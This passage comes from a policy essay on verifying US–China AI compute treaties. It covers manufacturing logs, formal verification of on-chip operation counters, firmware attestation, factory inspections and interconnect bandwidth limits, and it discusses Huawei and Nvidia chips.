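3. It publishes only this last hash, called the root, and updates it whenever it adds a batch of chips.

Changing or deleting any record would change the root, so it would no longer match the published root. TSMC could also prove that one chip was in the log without revealing the others. For 4 million chips, the tree has 22 levels, because 2^22 is about 4.2 million. The proof needs one hash per level, or 704 bytes with 32-byte hashes.

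The published root proves that TSMC had settled on a particular record by a certain date, but it doesn't show how many chips the record lists. Inspectors would need the full record from TSMC to find that out. They could then recompute the root, count the entries and look for gaps. If a wafer has room for 60 dies, the record should list all 60 as either shipped or scrapped.

However, the log can't show that the record was true when TSMC made it. TSMC could leave out whole wafers or record working dies as scrap. To hide the 1,600 chips in the earlier example, it could record one working die as scrap on each of 1,600 wafers, out of the 67,000 or more needed for 4 million chips. If many dies normally fail, one more per wafer would not stand out. The wafer counts suggested earlier would reduce the risk of false records, and inspectors could also watch workers destroy the scrap.

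Cankaya considers the worry about a false original record contrived, because someone would have had to make secret chips before governments had much reason to want them. That is a good argument about chips already in use, and a reason to publish the root soon. It is weaker for chips made after a treaty, when a government would have an obvious motive to hide some.

The log could also help expose false certificates. If Nvidia let inspectors compare its certificates with TSMC's record, they could look for any without a matching die. This would catch an emulated chip with an invented identity, but not one with a copied key, because the genuine chip's die would be in the record.

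The log doesn't record a chip's circuit, so an accelerator with a disconnected operation counter would still have a genuine identifier and a valid entry. Inspectors would have to open a sample of chips to find the change, although a complete log would give them a reliable list to sample from.

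## Chips designed and made by the party being verified

Suppose that the United States and China agree to limit training runs, and American inspectors have to rely on operation counters on the chips in Chinese data centers. Huawei designed the chips, SMIC made them and Chinese companies operate them. Even if the inspectors had a complete list of the chips and found that every sample matched its layout, they still couldn't be sure that the counters were accurate, because Huawei could have designed the layout to make them undercount.

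### Ascend production in 2026

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, estimates that Huawei produced 800,000 Ascend accelerators in 2025. Its median estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million, compared with 5.9 million Nvidia chips. Nvidia's chips are also much faster, so Huawei's output provides less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia's. The most powerful Ascend, the 950, has roughly half the performance of Nvidia's H100.

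The 950 contains two compute dies of about 400 square millimeters each. SMIC makes the chip on a process called N+3. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) describes N+3 as a 7-nanometer-class process that doesn't use extreme ultraviolet light. It fits about half as many transistors into each square millimeter as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's Vera Rubin.

Some of Huawei's Ascend chips contain parts made abroad. Epoch AI cites a teardown that found compute dies made by TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix in the 910C, Huawei's leading chip in 2025. TSMC needed a layout to make those dies, so the United States could perhaps get a copy without China's help. It would have to ask China for the layout of the 950.

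Huawei also brings out new designs quickly. City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026) reports that systems based on the 950 are in large-scale commercial use and that the 960 should be ready in the first quarter of 2027. ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT*, citing Bloomberg, reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia. If each ran at 2 × 10^14 operations per second, half the rate assumed earlier for the H100, those chips could reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations in under four days.

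### Checking the design as well as the silicon

If Huawei put a backdoor in the layout itself, every chip would contain it and delayering would show a perfect match. American inspectors would therefore have to confirm four things:

1. The silicon matches the layout.
2. The layout implements the list of gates and connections that Huawei has disclosed.
3. That list does what Huawei's code describes.
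4. The code does what the treaty requires and contains nothing that would defeat it.

Baker and colleagues discuss how a verifier could do this when it trusts neither the designer nor the manufacturer. China would first have to disclose the layout and code, at least for the parts that matter to the treaty. Inspectors could then take sample chips apart to confirm that China had given them the real layout.

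Next, software reconstructs the circuit from the shapes in the layout, a step called circuit extraction. It identifies transistors from overlapping shapes in the lowest layers, follows the metal wires between them and groups the transistors into gates. This is easier than reconstructing a circuit from microscope images, because the shapes in the file are exact. The inspectors can then compare the result with Huawei's list of gates.

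Chip designers routinely compare a layout with its circuit to catch their own mistakes. Treaty inspectors would also have to account for every component in the layout that Huawei's list leaves out. Baker and colleagues say the layout should contain no analog additions, because a list of digital gates would not describe a circuit like the one in the A2 attack.

The inspectors would then need to know whether the circuit always behaves correctly. Formal verification is a way to prove mathematically that a circuit obeys a written rule for every possible input. For an operation counter, the rule might be

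*C*(*t* + 1) = *C*(*t*) + *m*(*t*),

where *C*(*t*) is the count at the start of clock cycle *t*, and *m*(*t*) is the number of operations the chip completes during that cycle. The inspectors would prove that the count starts at zero and that no input can make the circuit break the rule in any state it can reach.

Ordinary testing cannot give this assurance. Suppose a backdoor stops the counter when the chip receives one particular 64-bit number. Trying all 2^64 possible numbers at a billion per second would take about 585 years. With formal verification, the proof would fail, and the software could often identify an input that stops the counter.

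Formal verification takes a lot of work and is hard to apply to complex designs, so Baker and colleagues suggest using it on a small block. But the block depends on signals from the rest of the chip. If the block were an operation counter, Huawei could add an undocumented instruction that multiplies numbers without reporting the operations to it, and the proof would still hold. Inspectors would also have to trace the counter's connections, as they would with a decoy block.

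### Firmware, signing keys and performance claims

Even if a chip's circuit is sound, its firmware can misreport the chip's work. Attestation checks firmware against a reference value that normally comes from the designer, so Huawei could supply a value that matches firmware that leaves some work out of its reports. Baker and colleagues suggest that the two sides create the reference value together by simulating an approved startup process on a protected computer that keeps private code secret. Both sides would need separate reasons to trust that computer.

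The rest of the software is also hard to check. The Linux operating system has millions of lines of code, and people have found more than 1,000 security flaws in it in recent years. A hypervisor, the program that keeps different users' software separate on one machine, can have only tens of thousands of lines. One security expert told Baker and colleagues that such a small hypervisor would be suitable even for high-stakes uses after extensive auditing.

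An operator could load approved firmware for a check and replace it afterwards. One proposed remedy is an on-chip counter that records how many clock cycles the chip runs without approved firmware. Huawei would design the counter, so inspectors would have to verify it too. Inspectors could also make checks at random times.

Designers can usually sign firmware updates, so Huawei could approve a dishonest update after the inspectors had finished. Baker and colleagues conclude that the verifier needs a secure way to revoke signing keys. The treaty could also require an American signature on each update, but then the United States could delay security fixes in Chinese data centers.

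Huawei might also understate how fast its chips are. If inspectors rely on the stated speed to calculate how much work a data center can do, any extra speed is available for undeclared work. If the chips in DeepSeek's planned data center had spare capacity equal to 20 percent of their declared work, that capacity could perform 10^25 operations in about 18 days. Baker and colleagues suggest comparing a new chip with known ones to get a rough estimate of its speed. For a precise figure, inspectors could work out from images how many operations the chip does per clock cycle, then measure its clock speed from its electromagnetic emissions.

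### Unsolved problems

Baker and colleagues list comparing a scanned layout with the designer's code as an open problem. Most problems on their list were receiving little or no research in early 2025, because commercial buyers can usually trust somebody in the supply chain. Grants for flexible hardware guarantees came to $4.1 million in 2024, and funders were expected to provide another $2 million to $10 million for hardware mechanisms more broadly. Baker and colleagues want the designs piloted, then attacked by intelligence agencies or contestants in an international competition, before manufacturers adopt them.

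A formal proof covers only the rules that somebody has written down. Inspectors can prove that a counter adds correctly, but they can't prove that an entire accelerator has no unwanted function without first defining what would count as unwanted. They would also have to repeat some of the work every year, because Huawei plans to update its chips annually. They could reuse a proof for a block that had not changed, but they would have to recheck its connections to the new accelerator.

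If they found a flaw in the silicon, China would have to stop using the affected chips for work covered by the treaty, or the United States would have to verify them another way.

### Inspectors inside the factory

Some proposals would have inspectors watch production instead of relying only on checks of finished chips. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for enforcing AI agreements. Six include tracking chip production, and three include factory inspections, among them a 2025 proposal by Harack and colleagues. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also includes both measures and argues that physical access can often substitute for technology that is not ready.

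Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that states register their chip factories and some of their manufacturing equipment. Inspectors would make random visits to confirm that each machine was at its registered location. A factory making guarantee processors would have continuous camera coverage and perhaps one representative of each major bloc on site. Some machines could be locked to the agreed design until an international representative authorized a change. Organizations other than the manufacturer would test the chips. Perhaps one in 1,000 finished devices would be tested more extensively, and at least some of those would be imaged.

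An inspector could count wafers and notice an unregistered mask, an unexplained batch or a machine working outside its schedule. But the inspector could not spot a swapped cell by watching, because wafers travel between machines in closed containers and their patterns are too small to see. A changed machine setting might alter the doping and look unusual only to a specialist.

Checking the masks would be more useful. If inspectors compared each mask with the approved layout before production, one check would cover every chip printed with that mask without destroying any. Cameras and seals could then help prevent anyone from substituting another mask.

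Comparing the masks with the layout would be difficult, though. Engineers distort the shapes on a mask so that they print correctly, and without extreme ultraviolet light SMIC has to split each of its finest layers across several masks. Inspectors would need to understand SMIC's corrections, which the company would want to keep secret. The comparison would also miss any backdoor already in the approved layout, so inspectors would still have to review the design.

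SMIC's size also makes a small hidden batch hard to spot. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecasts that SMIC will be able to process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026, of which Ascend production would need at most 20,000. The hidden six-month training run described earlier would take about 2,700 Ascends of average performance. If each has two 400-square-millimeter compute dies and half the dies on a wafer work, those dies would take about 80 wafers, which SMIC could process in about an hour at full capacity. Inspectors would have to watch more than the batches labeled as AI chips, because someone could hide 80 wafers among other products.

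The register would have to cover more than SMIC's existing plants. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei is adding two dedicated factories whose ownership is unclear. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could currently build a secret factory for frontier AI chips, because it would be too large and complex. As a last resort, they propose halting production at any factory that inspectors cannot track. This approach is easier when there are few factories to watch, but Ansari warns that production will not stay concentrated enough for hardware governance much longer.

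Inspectors could also count stacks of high-bandwidth memory to estimate the maximum number of accelerators, since this memory is the main limit on Huawei's production. But Huawei designs its own high-bandwidth memory and doesn't say who makes it, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026). About half of Huawei's expected output in 2026 is the 950PR, which Epoch AI thinks uses a more common kind of memory, so counting only high-bandwidth memory would miss those chips.

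The threat of losing customers would probably deter SMIC less than it would deter TSMC. SMIC earned 90.8 percent of its revenue in China in the third quarter of 2026 (Ma, 2026, *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*). Most of its customers would therefore be under the jurisdiction of the government that ordered the tampering. This strengthens the sceptic's fourth premise, that the motive would outweigh the risk.

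### China's problem with Nvidia's chips

China would have to go through the same steps to verify chips that Nvidia designs and TSMC makes. Production in Taiwan would give China little reassurance about the design. However, it makes it harder for the US government to have chips altered at the factory, because the government would need help from people at a foreign company.

Beijing has already blocked or discouraged purchases of Nvidia's chips over security worries, according to MEXC News' *Huawei’s aggressive AI chip target threatens Nvidia’s market dominance*, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. Nvidia's chief executive has tried to persuade Chinese buyers that the chips pose no threat.

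Sampling would be much harder for China because the United States has far more computing power in which to hide a training run. The following figures use Epoch AI's estimates for 2026 and its rough prices of $20,000 for an Ascend 950DT and $40,000 for an Nvidia B300. They assume that inspection always reveals an alteration and that altered chips don't count any of their work.

| | US inspectors checking Ascend chips | Chinese inspectors checking Nvidia chips |
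|---|---|---|
| Chips made in 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Total performance, in H100s | 880,000 | 23 million |
| Altered chips needed to hide 10^25 operations over six months | 2,700 | 410 |
| Random sample for a 95 percent chance of finding one | 1,650 | 43,000 |
| Value of the chips destroyed | $33 million | $1.7 billion |
| Chance of finding one by opening one chip in 1,000 | 93 percent | 34 percent |

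China would have to open about 26 times as many chips because Nvidia's total output is about 26 times as powerful. It could open fewer chips if the treaty set a higher limit on training. If the limit were 10^27 operations per run, a sample of about 430 Nvidia chips would be enough.

Both countries would also have to reveal trade secrets, but they would fear different consequences. The United States restricts chip exports partly to preserve its lead, and Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030. Detailed Nvidia designs or TSMC methods might help China catch up. American companies would probably learn less of commercial value from an Ascend, but inspectors at SMIC could discover which foreign machines and materials the company uses and where it gets them. Washington could then try to cut off those supplies. China might therefore insist that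 the inspectors work for an international body and not share such details with the US government, though it would be hard to make sure they complied.

### Security chips designed by both sides

A smaller security chip would require fewer disclosures. Both countries could examine its whole design without seeing the accelerator's, and they could make it on an older process. Aarne and Petrie consider three ways to produce one: adapt an existing design, create a new one together, or combine chips from rival blocs.

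Using an existing open design such as OpenTitan or Caliptra would save time, but its original designers might have hidden a weakness that later reviewers would miss. Aarne and Petrie point to speculation that the NSA deliberately weakened two American encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. A joint project could reduce this risk by requiring designers to explain why each choice is better than the alternatives, including any choice that hides a weakness.

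States that can't work together this closely could use the paired processors described earlier, one from each side. If the treaty required only verification, a mismatch between the processors' outputs could trigger an inspection instead of stopping the machine. Neither country could then use its processor to shut down the other's accelerators. The circuit that compares the outputs would still need an enclosure that both sides trusted.

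Aarne and Petrie suggest nesting enclosures from different blocs. Alternatively, the United States and China could make the enclosures for each other's accelerators. Each would have an incentive to make them hard to break into. Exchanging guarantee processors this way would probably not work, because a state could build in a flaw that let it restrict its rival's chips. Duplicating the security hardware might raise its cost from 5 percent of the accelerator's price to 10 percent, which Aarne and Petrie think would not necessarily make the plan unworkable.

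The two countries would also have to agree on where to make a joint chip. A plant in a third country with inspectors from both sides would be easier to accept than one in Arizona or Shanghai, especially if it made only the security chip. Both governments would still want to take random samples, because their inspectors might have missed something.

### Relying on evidence from outside the chip

A state can avoid many of these problems by relying less on features in its rival's chips. Baker and colleagues describe two other layers of verification that use devices outside the chips and three that rely on people or intelligence agencies. They expect that any one of the six layers could verify compliance if a state implements it fully. On-chip features might eventually give the most precise results, but the verifier must solve the hardest trust problems to use them. Cankaya's advice to give mutually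 trusted processors much lower priority is especially persuasive when the rival controls both the design and the factory.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes one method that does not depend on a trustworthy counter. Inspectors could allow fast connections within a group of, say, 128 chips but only a slow connection to the outside. The outside connection would be fast enough to send text to users but too slow for the data that chips exchange when they train a model together. If each Ascend ran at half the speed assumed for an H100, a group of 128 would need about 12 years to perform 10^25 operations. Inspectors would need physical access to the data center but not access to its code.

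This restriction would suit data centers that only serve existing models, because it would also block permitted large training runs. China might object that the restriction would hurt it more than the United States, because Huawei compensates for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 chips, compared with 72 in Nvidia's NVL72 rack. A larger limit would be possible, since 384 Ascend chips at the same speed would still need about four years to reach 10^25 operations, but 8,000 chips would need only about ten weeks.

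External methods still require some knowledge of the accelerators. A bandwidth limit, for example, protects less if the chips are much faster than their designer claims. Inspectors would therefore have reason to open a few Ascend chips and work out their maximum speed. They could do that without proving that Huawei's counters, firmware and keys were trustworthy.
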